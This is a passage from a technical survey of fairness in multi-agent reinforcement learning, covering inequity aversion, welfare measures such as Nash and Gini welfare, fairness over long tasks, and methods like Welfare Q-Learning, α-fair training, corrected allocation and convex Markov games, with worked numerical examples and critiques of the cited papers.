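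In an earlier experiment, De Jong and colleagues asked 50 students and staff members to place a robot between two shelves so that all customers of a shop would be satisfied. The researchers told them that 60% of customers would want the item on shelf A and 40% the item on shelf B. Placing the robot at A minimises the average wait, but 45 people put it elsewhere, mostly between A and the middle.

To model this, suppose that the shelves are 2 units apart and the robot is a units from A. Customers for A wait a + 1 and customers for B wait 3 − a. Taking a shorter wait as a higher payoff gives A's customers 3 − a and B's customers a + 1. With priorities of 0.6 and 0.4 and full weights, the perceived payoffs are equal when

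(3 − a)/0.6 = (a + 1)/0.4,

so a = 0.6, which was the most common choice. Ordinary inequity aversion would put the robot in the middle however popular shelf A was.

This flexibility makes the model harder to use. De Jong and colleagues assume that the priorities are true and known to everyone. In an ultimatum game with α = 0.6 and full weights, a responder with the same priority as the proposer accepts any offer of at least 27.3, but one with four times the proposer's priority requires at least 60. If the proposer thinks the ratio is 3 instead of 4, it may offer 52.9 and get nothing because the responder rejects the offer. A responder can also gain by exaggerating its priority if the proposer believes it.

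The learning rule needn't change, since it only receives a different utility. But each agent has four parameters instead of two, and de Jong and colleagues say this makes it very difficult to calculate the expected solution and check what the agents have learned.

### When intentions matter

Inequity aversion and priority awareness are both based only on outcomes, not on how they came about. Suppose a responder with α = 0.6 receives an offer of 20 out of 100. Its utility from accepting is 20 − 0.6 × 60 = −16, so it rejects the offer regardless of what else the proposer could have done.

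People seem to consider the proposer's alternatives when they judge an offer. The survey describes experiments in which responders punished a low offer more often if the proposer had chosen it than if it came from a random device, such as a die. Responders also rejected an offer of 20% much less often when the proposer could only give 20% or 80%. No fairer split was available, and the only alternative would have left the proposer with the smaller share.

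Rabin (1993) and Falk and Fischbacher (2006) tried to model this. In both models, an agent wants to reward kindness and punish unkindness. To judge whether an offer is kind, the responder needs to know what else the proposer could have done and what the proposer expected to happen. An offer of 20 might be unkind from a proposer that expected the responder to accept almost anything, but less so from one that wrongly believed 20 was generous. The responder's utility therefore depends on its beliefs about the proposer's beliefs as well as on the payoffs.

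The automaton in the 2008 experiments cannot represent such beliefs. It receives two utilities and moves towards the better demand. If utility depends on beliefs, the same division can have a high utility in one round and a low one later because the agents' expectations have changed. A learner that ignored this would mistake a change in beliefs for a change in the value of its action. To avoid that, it would need a model of the other agent's beliefs, and that model would have to change as both agents learned.

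Random exploration also makes an agent's intentions hard to judge. An automaton with a mean demand of 60 and a spread of 5 will sometimes demand 72 by chance, not in a deliberate attempt to take advantage. A responder that judged intentions would have to estimate the proposer's mean from many rounds before it could tell whether a low offer came from exploration or from the proposer's usual policy.

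## Why are fairness measures hard to optimise over long tasks?

The bargaining automata divided a new sum in every round, so a designer could judge each round separately. In a task with many steps, someone who gets nothing now may get plenty later, and the total is usually what matters. Learning algorithms handle long tasks one step at a time, but most fairness measures can't be split into steps.

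Much of the research studies one learner that serves several users, so each step produces a list of rewards, one per user. The same mathematics applies to a team of agents with a shared fair objective. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery company whose program maximises completed deliveries and neglects some locations. The engineers raise the reward for serving those locations, and the program neglects others instead. Maximising a weighted sum of rewards often has this effect, which is why researchers turn to fairness measures that aren't sums.

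### The recursion and how fairness breaks it

Reinforcement learning rests on a rule called the Bellman equation. With a single reward to maximise, the value of a state s is

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state. The value now is the reward now plus the discounted value later, for the best available action. A learner can therefore improve its estimate for one state from its estimates for the next, without considering the whole task. This works because rewards add up. If the learner has already earned 10, that 10 is part of the total whatever it does next, so it can't affect which action is best.

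A fairness measure applies to past and future rewards together, so the best next action can depend on what each user has already received, unlike when maximising a simple sum of rewards. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, user 1 has already received 10 and user 2 nothing, and the last action can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). Suppose fairness is measured by generalised Gini welfare, with a weight of 0.8 on the lower payoff and 0.2 on the higher. If only future rewards count, (0, 10) scores 2 and (5, 5) scores 5. With past rewards included, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so (0, 10) is the fairer choice.

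If user 2 had been the one with 10, the totals would be (0, 20) and (5, 15), and choosing (5, 5) would be fairer. So the best action in the same state depends on who was rewarded before. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a program that buys desserts for a household needs a record of who got their favourite last week.

### Remembering past rewards

The usual remedy is to add each user's total so far to the state. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, set out how this restores the recursion. If R is the list of totals and W is the fairness measure, the learner's reward for a step that pays r is

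W(R + r) − W(R).

These increases add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare, because the intermediate values cancel. The learner is again maximising an ordinary sum. In the example above, the Gini score starts at 2, so the learner receives 8 for (0, 10) and 5 for (5, 5).

Fairness measures are hard to optimise over long tasks because the agents' reward totals can combine in so many ways. In a task with 100 steps, five agents and rewards of 0 or 1, each agent's total can be any whole number from 0 to 100. That gives up to 101⁵, or about 10.5 billion, combinations, and a learner that uses a table needs a separate estimate for each combination in every state of the original task. Discounting increases the number of possible totals because early rewards count for more than late ones. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, no two different reward histories have the same discounted total,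 so a single agent has 2¹⁰⁰ possible totals.

No efficient algorithm can maximise Nash welfare in every task unless P = NP. Fan and colleagues prove this with a task in which items arrive one at a time and the learner gives each to one of the users. The task has only as many states as items and involves no chance, but finding the best policy requires solving the problem of dividing indivisible goods to maximise Nash welfare. Even getting within a certain constant factor of the maximum is NP-hard.

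Fan and colleagues' own algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a table of each user's expected future rewards for every state and action. To choose an action, it adds the rewards each user has received so far to these estimates and picks the action with the fairest totals. It ignores past rewards when it updates the estimates, so the table doesn't need a separate entry for every combination of totals. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are therefore not those of the best policy.

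They also prove that the estimates converge, but the proof seems to have a gap. It requires that a small difference between two tables always shrinks after an update. Suppose one table lists the future rewards of two actions as (9, 4.01) and (4, 9), and another lists them as (9, 4) and (4, 9.01). The tables differ by only 0.01, but Nash welfare is highest for the first action in one table and the second action in the other, so the updates use pairs of rewards that differ by 5. Near-ties cause the same kind of jump in equilibria.

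Welfare Q-Learning still did well in two small simulations. In the first, a taxi had to serve several routes but could carry only one passenger at a time. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest average Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. The best weighted sum had the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because it favoured the shortest routes. A simple policy that served one route for 227 steps and then switched to the next came close to Welfare Q-Learning, but did less well in the second simulation, where resources appeared at random. Learning slowed as the number of users grew.

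A neural network can take the totals as inputs and generalise between similar ones, so it doesn't need the table. The inference-time paper trains such a network to adjust the choices of a policy that had learned only to maximise total reward. In a simulated farm with four crops, the adjustment raised the total from about 700 to 804 for one learning algorithm. The paper calls the results fair as well as efficient, but about 90% of the reward still came from one crop, and only 0.03 came from the least-harvested crop. A policy that the same algorithm trained on Gini welfare from the start got 52 from its worst crop and 483 in total. Training for fairness wasn't reliable either, because with a second algorithm practically all of the reward came from one crop.

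### Fair on average, or fair each time?

When chance is involved, a designer must also decide whether to average before or after measuring fairness. Suppose one policy always pays two users (4, 4), while another tosses a coin and pays either (10, 0) or (0, 10). Measured by the minimum, they score as follows:

| Policy | Average returns | Fairness of average returns | Average fairness of returns |
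|---|---|---|---|
| Always (4, 4) | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss scores higher under the first criterion, and the equal payment scores higher under the second. Nash welfare, taken as the geometric mean, gives the same scores. The order of averaging makes no difference with the plain sum.

In the repeated concert game, the fairness of average returns is the same for a single coin toss and for weekly tosses, but the average minimum is 20 with a single toss and about 24 with weekly tosses.

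The two criteria also differ in whether the learner needs a memory. Suppose a coin toss gives a reward of 10 to one of two users, and the learner then decides who gets another 10. With memory, it can give the second reward to the other user, so both always end up with 10. Without memory, the best it can do is toss a second coin. Both users still average 10, but half the time one of them gets 20 and the other nothing. The minimum of the average returns is 10 in both cases, while the average of the minimum return is 10 with memory and 5 without. Fan and colleagues extend this to n users, where a policy without memory can't achieve an average Nash welfare above 1/n, while one with memory achieves 1.

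Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, prove that memory is never needed to optimise the fairness of average returns, as long as the policy can randomise. A user's average return depends only on how often the learner takes each action in each state, allowing for discounting, and a randomised policy without memory can match those frequencies for any policy with memory. If the rewards and rules of the task are known, a designer can also compute the best policy for this criterion efficiently, at least for Nash and Gini welfare.

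Working backwards from the last step can fail when the goal is to maximise the smallest average return among users. Suppose a task begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, user 1 gets 10, user 2 gets 0, and the task ends. On tails, the learner chooses between (0, 10) and (5, 5). Before the toss, planning to choose (0, 10) gives average returns of 5 and 5, while planning to choose (5, 5) gives 7.5 and 2.5, so the first plan has the higher minimum. But after tails, (5, 5) has the higher minimum for the returns that remain, so a learner that works backwards would choose the worse plan.

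Remembering past rewards doesn't help here, because nobody has received anything when the learner chooses. The choice depends on what user 1 would have received if the coin had landed heads. Decision theorists call this problem dynamic inconsistency, and Siddique, Weng and Zimmer give a similar example. They show that the problem goes away if the designer measures the average reward per step over an endless task and the learner can always get back to the states that matter. The starting point then has no effect on what the best policy can achieve.

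### The argument over the two criteria

Fan and colleagues prefer averaging the fairness of each run's returns to measuring the fairness of average returns, because a policy that is unfair in every run can score well on the second measure. In their example, one policy gives 1 to a user picked at random and nothing to the other, while an alternative always gives both slightly less than 0.5. The first policy scores higher on the fairness of average returns because each user averages 0.5, even though its Nash welfare is zero in every run.

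Siddique, Weng and Zimmer treat the fairness of average returns as the right objective. They adapted three learning algorithms to it but acknowledge that one of them, based on a deep Q-network, optimises the average fairness of returns instead. They accept this because the average fairness can't exceed the fairness of the averages, so it is a lower bound on the score they want. But the bound can be very loose. If fairness is measured by the minimum return, the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has a lower bound of 0 and a score of 5.

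The inference-time paper takes the same side more firmly, arguing that optimising average fairness can't ensure fair treatment because the welfare function is nonlinear. Nonlinearity explains why the two criteria differ, but it isn't a reason to prefer either. The paper's method also optimises average fairness, the criterion the paper rejects. The step-by-step increases in welfare add up to the welfare of the returns in a single run, so a learner that maximises the average of this sum is maximising average fairness. With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the equal payment scores 4 under both the paper's stated objective and its method, but the coin toss scores 5 under the stated objective and 2 under the method.

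The earlier 2026 paper by Siddique and colleagues, which gave the example with (0, 10) and (5, 5), measures the fairness of average returns and claims that policies with memory can be fairer. The 2020 result implies that policies with memory can only match the best randomised policy without memory. In the example, if user 1 always arrives with 10, always choosing (0, 10) needs no memory. The version with memory did score higher in the paper's experiments, perhaps because the version without memory didn't randomise.

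*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) considers systems with interchangeable users, such as a taxi platform with identical drivers. It proves that the designer can maximise the fairness of the drivers' average returns by maximising their average income, as long as the policy ignores which driver is which. The proof takes any policy and shuffles the drivers' labels at random, which gives every driver the same average return without changing the total.

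This makes the problem much easier, since the program only has to track how many drivers are in each situation. However, the fairness measure then no longer affects which policy is best. For example, the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) ranks above (4, 4) because its total is higher, even though one driver earns nothing.

How much this matters depends on whether the same people face the decision repeatedly. If two users face the coin toss 100 times, each receives 500 on average, compared with 400 under the equal payment, and both have more than 400 about 94% of the time. A designer who treats the 100 rounds as one long task will prefer the coin toss by either criterion, because even the user who ends up with less receives about 460 on average. If each person faces the decision only once, the loser has no later round to make up the loss. Choosing a criterion therefore partly means choosing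 the period over which people should be treated fairly.

### Slopes and kinks

Many algorithms improve a policy in small steps, so they need to know how much the fairness score changes when one user's return changes slightly. This slope differs greatly between measures. The table gives the slopes when one user has a return of 0.01 and the other has 10:

| Measure | Slope for the user with 0.01 | Slope for the user with 10 | Kinks |
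|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | None |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | At ties for the lowest return |
| Gini, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | At any tie |
| Logarithm of Nash welfare | 100 | 0.1 | None for positive returns |
| α-fairness, α = 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 | None for positive returns |

The minimum of the users' returns depends only on the worst-off user. A learner maximising it would accept a change from returns of 4 and 6 to returns of 4.01 and 4.1, which lowers user 2's return by 1.9 and raises user 1's by only 0.01. The minimum also has a kink where the two returns are equal, and the best outcome often lies there. Suppose user 1 gets x and user 2 gets 10 − x. The slope of the minimum is 1 when x is below 5 and −1 when x is above 5, so a learner that starts at 4.9 and follows the slope with a step size of 0.3 keeps moving between 4.9 and 5.2. Smaller steps reduce the swings.

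Gini welfare gives every user some weight. With weights of 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the better-off one, the learner accepts a loss to the better-off user only if it is less than four times the gain to the worse-off one. But the weights swap when the users' ranking changes, and the learner has to rank them using estimated returns. If the true returns are 5 and 5.1 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the learner gives the larger weight to the better-off user about 36% of the time. Such mistakes do limited harm, because they are likely only when the returns are close.

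These kinks haven't prevented learning in practice. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer trained programs on Gini welfare to control traffic lights on four roads and to share bandwidth among 16 computers. In both tasks, these programs scored higher on Gini welfare and treated the roads or computers more equally than programs trained with the same algorithms on the plain sum.

The logarithm of Nash welfare is smooth when all returns are positive, but it is undefined at zero and steep near it. Its slope with respect to a user's return is 1 divided by that return, so the slope is 100 at a return of 0.01. If the learner estimates a return of 0.01 when the true return is 0.02, it gives that user twice the correct weight. The product form avoids the steep slope, but its slope can be close to zero when returns are small. If ten users all have returns of 0.01, the slope for each is 0.01⁹, or 10⁻¹⁸, which gives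 the learner almost no guidance.

Fan and colleagues deal with zeros by adding a small constant to each return before taking the logarithm. The size of this constant can change which outcome ranks higher. Without it, Nash welfare ranks returns of 2 and 2 above 0 and 9, since the products are 4 and 0. With a constant of 1, the products become 9 and 10, so the outcome that leaves one user with nothing ranks higher. With a constant of 0.1, they are 4.41 and 0.91, and the equal division ranks higher again.

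A constant also weakens one of Nash welfare's advantages, which is that a designer needn't put everyone's rewards on the same scale. Multiplying all of one user's rewards by the same number doesn't change which policy has the highest Nash welfare. Fan and colleagues tested this with a program that collected gold, gems and swords. When they raised the reward for swords to 50, a program that maximised a weighted sum switched to collecting swords and ignored gems, while the program that maximised Nash welfare hardly changed its behaviour.

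The scale of a fairness measure can also make a theoretical result look worse than it is. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives bounds on how much Nash welfare a learner loses during learning. With n users and H steps per episode, the upper bound contains a factor of Hⁿ⁺¹ and the lower bound a factor of (H/2)ⁿ. For five users and 10 steps, these factors are 1,000,000 and 3,125. Much of this growth seems to come from the scale of Nash welfare, which multiplies the users' returns together. Five returns of up to 10 each can give a product as high as 100,000.

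### Inequity aversion over many steps

Inequity aversion, as Fehr and Schmidt defined it, compares payoffs from a single round. In a Markov game, agents receive rewards at different times, so comparing them step by step would penalise inequality even among agents that simply take turns. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, compare running totals instead. After each step t, agent j's running total is

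eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly past rewards fade. (Multiplying by 1 − γλ would turn this into a running average.) Each agent learns from its own reward minus the two Fehr-Schmidt penalties for inequality, with running totals in place of payoffs.

Suppose that γλ is 0.9, and that agent 1 earns 1 in the first step and agent 2 earns 1 in the second. Agent 1 leads by 1 after the first step. After the second, the running totals are 0.9 and 1, so the gap is 0.1. It would be 1 if the agents compared only their latest rewards.

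This method gives each agent an ordinary reward at every step, so the recursion works if the agent can see the running totals. It also changes the objective. If agent 1 collects ten apples and agent 2 then collects ten, the final totals are equal, but the agents were penalised while the totals were unequal.

Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in two games on a grid, each with five agents that earned a reward of 1 for every apple they collected. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when a distant river fills with waste. Someone has to stop collecting apples to clean the river, which benefits everyone. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents pick bare never recovers. In both games, an agent could also fine another, which subtracted 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's.

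Selfish learners did badly in both games. The effect of inequity aversion depended on its kind:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Agents dislike being ahead | Large improvement, but only if most agents have this dislike | Small improvement when all five have it |
| Agents dislike being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent has it |

In Cleanup, an agent penalised for earning more than the others can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this creates apples for them. Two of the five agents learned to clean regularly. In Harvest, an agent penalised for earning less than the others fines those that take too much, which discourages them while they are still overharvesting. But the fines destroyed a large share of the group's earnings. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefits disappeared in both games. This suggests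 that the penalties help mainly by giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise appear much later.

In three smaller games, the agents also acted on inequality when they gained nothing by it. Agents that disliked being ahead gave apples away even when this reduced their own supply. Agents that disliked being behind pressed a button that removed a richer agent's apples.

The results show that inequity aversion can help a group cooperate, but they are weaker evidence that it makes agents fair in the way people are. The best settings were α = 5 and β = 0.05, so the agents minded being behind a hundred times as much as being ahead. De Jong and colleagues used 0.6 and 0.3. Hughes and colleagues warn that selfish agents can exploit those that dislike being ahead, and that a designer has to choose the right mix of agents for each game.

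The method also requires every agent to see every other agent's running total. Hughes and colleagues object to training agents on the group's total reward partly because privacy may keep that total hidden, but an agent that can see everyone's rewards could add them up itself. Later researchers have tried to reduce the information needed. According to the inference-time paper, Jiang and Lu (2019) used gossip, in which agents exchange information with one another instead of reporting to a central program. Others have replaced inequity aversion with a welfare function, as in the 2026 work that added Nash welfare to each agent's objective, but each agent still needs some estimate of how the others are doing. If agents rely on each other's reports for this, one that understates its rewards will look worse off than it is, and agents optimising for fairness will hold back for its benefit.

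## What do designers optimise instead, and what do they give up?

Most designers now choose a measure of fairness first. They use an equilibrium, if at all, only to describe where learning stops or to check that no agent could gain much by deviating from it. They can build the measure into every agent's objective or have a central program apply it by correcting the agents' decisions.

### One objective for every agent

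A company that owns all its agents can train them to maximise the same welfare function. In June 2026, Xu and colleagues did this with α-fairness. Their method uses the advantage Aⱼ(s, a), which is how much more agent j can expect if the agents take joint action a in state s than if they follow their current policies. A team that maximises the plain sum adds up the agents' advantages. The α-fair version first divides each one by a power of that agent's return:

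A_F(s, a) = Σⱼ Aⱼ(s, a)/(ν + Vⱼ)ᵅ,

where Vⱼ is agent j's expected return from the start of the task and ν is a small constant, 0.1 in the experiments.

Suppose two agents expect returns of 1 and 9. A gain for the poorer agent counts 2.9 times as much as an equal gain for the richer one at α = 0.5, 8.3 times as much at α = 1, and 24 times as much at α = 1.5. The weights change during training. If the poorer agent's return rises to 4 while the richer agent's stays at 9, the poorer agent's gains count only 2.2 times as much at α = 1.

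The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order, and each takes into account the changes others have just made. An agent looks for the policy with the largest weighted advantage, minus a penalty for moving far from its old policy. Keeping the old policy scores zero, so an agent never has to accept a change that scores below zero. The shared objective can't fall because the penalty is large enough to cover any error in the estimate.

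In practice the penalty is too large to use. With five agents, α = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, the penalty for changing a policy by 0.01 is about 220,000, while the estimated improvement can't exceed 5,000. The change is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of distance between probability distributions. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues drop the penalty and limit the size of each change instead, in some cases to 0.01. The proof therefore covers a far more cautious procedure than the one they tested.

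The theory also requires that agents see the whole state and that rewards are never negative. A designer could remove negative rewards by adding a constant to every reward, but this weakens the fairness. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every return. The returns of 1 and 9 become 101 and 109, and the poorer agent's gains count only 8% more than the richer one's.

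The procedure approaches Nash equilibria of a game in which every agent's payoff is the shared objective. In the four-player public goods game, an agent that stops contributing while the others continue gains 5 dollars but cuts Nash welfare from 160,000 to 84,375. An agent maximising Nash welfare would therefore keep contributing. If it maximised its own money instead, it would stop, so the equilibrium lasts only as long as every agent keeps the objective that the designer gave it.

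### What the shared objective achieved

Xu and colleagues tested the method on versions of Cleanup and Harvest, the two apple-collecting games Hughes and colleagues used. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when all agents collect equally and approaches 1 when one agent collects everything. In Harvest, the fair agents seemed to collect slightly more apples, and share them more equally, than agents trained the same way on the plain sum. In Cleanup, the gain in apples was minimal, and an earlier method by the same researchers seemed to do better. These comparisons are imprecise because Xu and colleagues report them as learning curves rather than final figures.

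Raising α generally made the outcome more equal, but training became unstable when α was above 1. The objective then depends almost entirely on the worst-off agents, and if one of them fails to explore, the whole team's updates become erratic. In Cleanup, one version needed a limit on policy changes ten times tighter at α = 1.5 than at lower values.

The earlier method, from February 2026, adds λ times the logarithms of the others' returns to the logarithm of each agent's own return. With λ = 1, all agents share the same objective, the logarithmic form of Nash welfare. When Xu and colleagues tried this in Cleanup with seven agents, the group collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, compared with about 40 for agents trained on the plain sum of returns. Under the plain sum, only two agents learned to pick apples, while the rest cleaned the river or did nothing, and the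 Gini index was near 0.8.

A team that maximised the plain sum perfectly would collect at least as many apples as any other, so the agents trained on the sum must have learned badly. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because an agent trained on the plain sum gets credit for apples that others would have picked anyway, which makes it hard to tell which of its own actions help. Dividing by returns reduces that interference. In the June experiments, which used longer episodes and stronger learning methods for the plain sum, the difference was much smaller.

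The agents also did better when they weren't completely impartial. Among the values of λ in the main comparison, 0.7 produced the most apples, while λ = 1 did worst on both apples and equality. At 0.2, the agents were too selfish to coordinate the cleaning, and the harvest fell. The Gini index stayed between 0.05 and 0.2 throughout, but apples were plentiful. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that seven agents were too few to create real scarcity, which is when a fairness objective matters most. They also have no proof that the method converges.

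In earlier work, Jiang and Lu (2019) built fairness into rewards that depend on what has already happened. Xu and colleagues object that such rewards change an agent's task as it learns. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021) used equivariant policies, under which agents that swap places also swap actions. They found that fairness reduced the team's performance only slightly when its agents were skilled at the task, and more when they were not.

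### Correcting decisions after training

Retraining takes time, and agents that belong to different owners may have no reason to accept a fair objective. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, leave the agents as they are and change how a central program hands out resources. Each agent estimates its long-term return Q from each action and reports it to the program. An ordinary program would choose the feasible allocation with the highest total. Theirs first replaces each Q with

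(1 − β)Q + β(ΔF + δG).

Here ΔF is how much the fairness measure would rise if this agent's total grew by Q and nobody else's changed. The correction G is the difference between ΔF and the average rise if another agent took the resource instead, multiplied by how much this agent could gain over its worst option. The designer sets β, the weight on fairness, and δ, the strength of the correction.

For example, two agents have 10 and 2 so far, and a new resource is worth 4 to the richer agent and 3 to the poorer one. If fairness is the sum of logarithms, ΔF is ln(14/10), or 0.34, for the richer agent and ln(5/2), or 0.92, for the poorer one. Without the correction, the poorer agent gets the resource only if β is above 0.63. With δ = 0.5, that threshold falls to 0.28.

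The correction matters most when fairness requires an agent to give something up. Kumar and Yeoh tested a task in which four agents compete for one job over 100 steps, and the agent holding the job loses a step's reward when it hands the job over. An agent that never gives up the job earns 100. The agents earn 50 in total if they switch constantly, and 96, or 24 each, if they each take one long shift. Without the correction, the program never takes the job from its first holder, even at β = 1, because more income for the holder still counts as a small improvement, while giving up the job counts as none.

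With the correction, the program found nearly the best arrangement for α-fairness at a δ of about 0.1. Generalised Gini welfare needed a δ of about 0.3 before the correction had a noticeable effect. Kumar and Yeoh found these settings by trying many combinations of β and δ, so a designer avoids retraining but still needs a realistic simulation to test the combinations.

They also simulated 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan, using real requests from one morning period. As β rose, their method steadily reduced differences in drivers' numbers of trips, while a variant of an earlier method eventually made those differences larger than they were with no correction. In another test, the program assigned each household one of four kinds of homelessness assistance, and Kumar and Yeoh compared groups defined by each of 38 household features. For 90% of the features, their method could cut the Gini index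 of the groups' predicted rates of return to homelessness by 60%, although greater equality can raise the overall rate.

Under several measures, including α-fairness and the minimum, the sum of the separate ΔF values never exceeds the true rise in fairness, provided that the agents' estimates are accurate and nobody loses. The two are equal for α-fairness, but for the minimum the sum can be too low to be useful. If two agents both have 5 and both could gain 1, neither gain alone raises the minimum, so the program assigns no benefit to an allocation that would raise it to 6.

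The proof also leaves out the correction, and the method fails in the job task without it. The estimates describe returns under the old way of allocating resources, so they become less accurate once the program starts to allocate differently.

### A fairness term in the utility, and a search for an equilibrium

*Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Nash equilibrium but widens what agents can value. In an ordinary Markov game, an agent's payoff is a sum of rewards. In a convex Markov game, it can be any continuous, concave function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Concavity means that a mixture of two patterns of behaviour never scores less than the average of their scores. A designer can therefore penalise unequal attendance at two concerts over the long run, which can't be judged from any single evening.

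Gemp and colleagues prove that such a game always has an equilibrium in which each agent follows one stationary policy. Finding one is at least as hard as in an ordinary Markov game. Their program requires the game's rules and control of all the policies during the search. It derives an upper bound on exploitability that takes little computation to evaluate, then adjusts the policies to reduce that bound, but it is not guaranteed to succeed.

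They tried it on the repeated concert game with the same payoffs as in this report. Each agent could base its choice on where both went the previous evening. They subtracted the square of a gap from each agent's ordinary payoff. The gap was the difference between the share of evenings that follow a joint visit to Bach and the share that follow a joint visit to Stravinsky. In all ten trials from random starting points, the agents reached the same result, with a gap of about 0.00002 and exploitability of at most 0.000025.

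By both measures this is almost perfect, but each agent chose its favourite concert 60% of the time, whatever had happened the evening before. That is the mixed equilibrium of the single-evening game, and it gives each agent only 1.2. Alternating between the concerts is also an equilibrium and would give each agent about 2.5. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the two shares would then differ by only about 0.005.

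The program seems to have missed the better solution because of the formula it minimises, which measures how much an agent's utility would change if the agent shifted probability between actions. In this experiment, the formula could reach zero only if each agent was indifferent between all its actions, as in the mixed equilibrium. An agent that alternates is far from indifferent, because it would lose the whole evening's payoff by going to the wrong concert.

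Other experiments worked better. In these, the program began with a bonus for varied behaviour and gradually removed it, much as one lowers the temperature in a quantal response equilibrium. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents reached a partly cooperative equilibrium worth 0.47 each, compared with 0.33 for constant defection. Gemp and colleagues also started from a penalty for departing from how people had played the same game. The final policy earned 0.48 per agent and had an exploitability of 0.00014, while the human policy earned slightly less, 0.46, and had an exploitability of 0.47. This is more encouraging than the concert result for a designer who wants agents to behave somewhat like people without being easy to exploit.

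### Learning to share losses

To fix a fairness term in advance, someone must decide how much each agent should care about the others. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, let the agents learn this while they learn the task. Each agent tries to minimise a loss. It can keep all of its loss or pass shares of it to other agents, and it learns from the part it keeps plus whatever the others pass to it. Passing shares does not change the agents' total loss.

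In one prisoner's dilemma, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses 0 and the other loses 4. If each agent passes a share p of its loss to the other, an agent facing a cooperator loses 1 by cooperating and 4p by defecting. An agent facing a defector loses 4(1 − p) by cooperating and 3 by defecting. When p is above 1/4, cooperating is better in both cases, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. In the earlier example, the fairness term with λ couldn't remove mutual defection.

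The agents choose their shares to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. In the example it is 6/2, or 3, before sharing and 1 afterwards. Computing it is impractical in most games, so each agent uses a local estimate, which leads it to keep its current shares while losses fall and change them when losses rise. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries a random change to its shares for a while and moves in the opposite direction if its loss goes up. All agents begin by keeping their own losses, and a penalty discourages them from moving far from that.

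Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that the total loss is conserved. They cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that no mechanism can be fully efficient, balance its budget, attract self-interested agents and make the intended behaviour an equilibrium all at once. They aim to come close to meeting all four conditions.

Fairness isn't on that list, and the price of anarchy depends only on the total loss. If one arrangement gives two agents losses of 50 each and another gives them losses of 1 and 98, the second has the lower total but is much less equal. Letting the agents learn from shared losses doesn't help the one that loses 98 unless they actually compensate each other. Gemp and colleagues do derive a version of their estimate for the largest loss instead of the total. They also report sensible behaviour in a test where a team may have to give up reward to save one member.

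### What each method requires

| Method | Who controls the agents | What someone must observe | Can a selfish agent exploit it? | Is the objective smooth? | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared α-fairness | One designer trains them all | The full state and every agent's rewards | Yes | Yes, for positive returns | Shared welfare never falls, in the idealised procedure |
| Own return plus λ times the others' (logarithms) | One designer sets every objective | Every agent's rewards during training | Yes, less so when λ is small | Yes, for positive returns | Nothing about convergence |
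| Corrected allocation | Owners train them, but a central program allocates | Each agent's estimates and past total | Yes, by exaggerating | It needn't be, since no agent trains on it | A lower bound on the fairness gain, if estimates are accurate |
| Convex Markov game | A central program computes all policies | The rules of the game | Only slightly, if measured exploitability is low and the others keep their policies | Usually, but kinks are allowed | An equilibrium exists, but the search may miss it |
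| Shared losses | Each agent learns its own shares | The losses that others pass on | Yes, by ignoring them | The estimate has a kink, but agents can learn by trial instead | The total loss is conserved |

The low exploitability in the convex Markov game is measured using utilities that include the fairness term. An agent that cared only about its own reward might gain more by changing its strategy. In the concert game, such an agent couldn't gain by doing this, because the result is also an equilibrium for selfish agents.

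### When the fair optimum is hard to find

Maximising a welfare function avoids the problem of computing an equilibrium, but it can be computationally hard too. For example, maximising Nash welfare can be NP-hard when a learner must divide indivisible items. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Pagano and Schlenga, 2026) proves that it can also be NP-hard when agents form teams. In its model, each agent assigns a value to every other agent, and its payoff is the sum of the values it assigns to its teammates. An agent on its own gets 0. The paper defines Nash welfare as the geometric mean of these payoffs and considers only divisions in which no agent would rather be alone.

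Dividing agents into teams to maximise Nash welfare is NP-hard even when any two agents are either friends, who value each other at 1, or enemies, who value each other so negatively that one enemy outweighs any number of friends. Every team must then consist entirely of friends. If no four agents are all friends with each other, teams have at most three members, so no agent can get more than 2. Nash welfare reaches 2 only if everyone can be placed in a team of three friends, and deciding whether such a division exists is a classic NP-complete problem.

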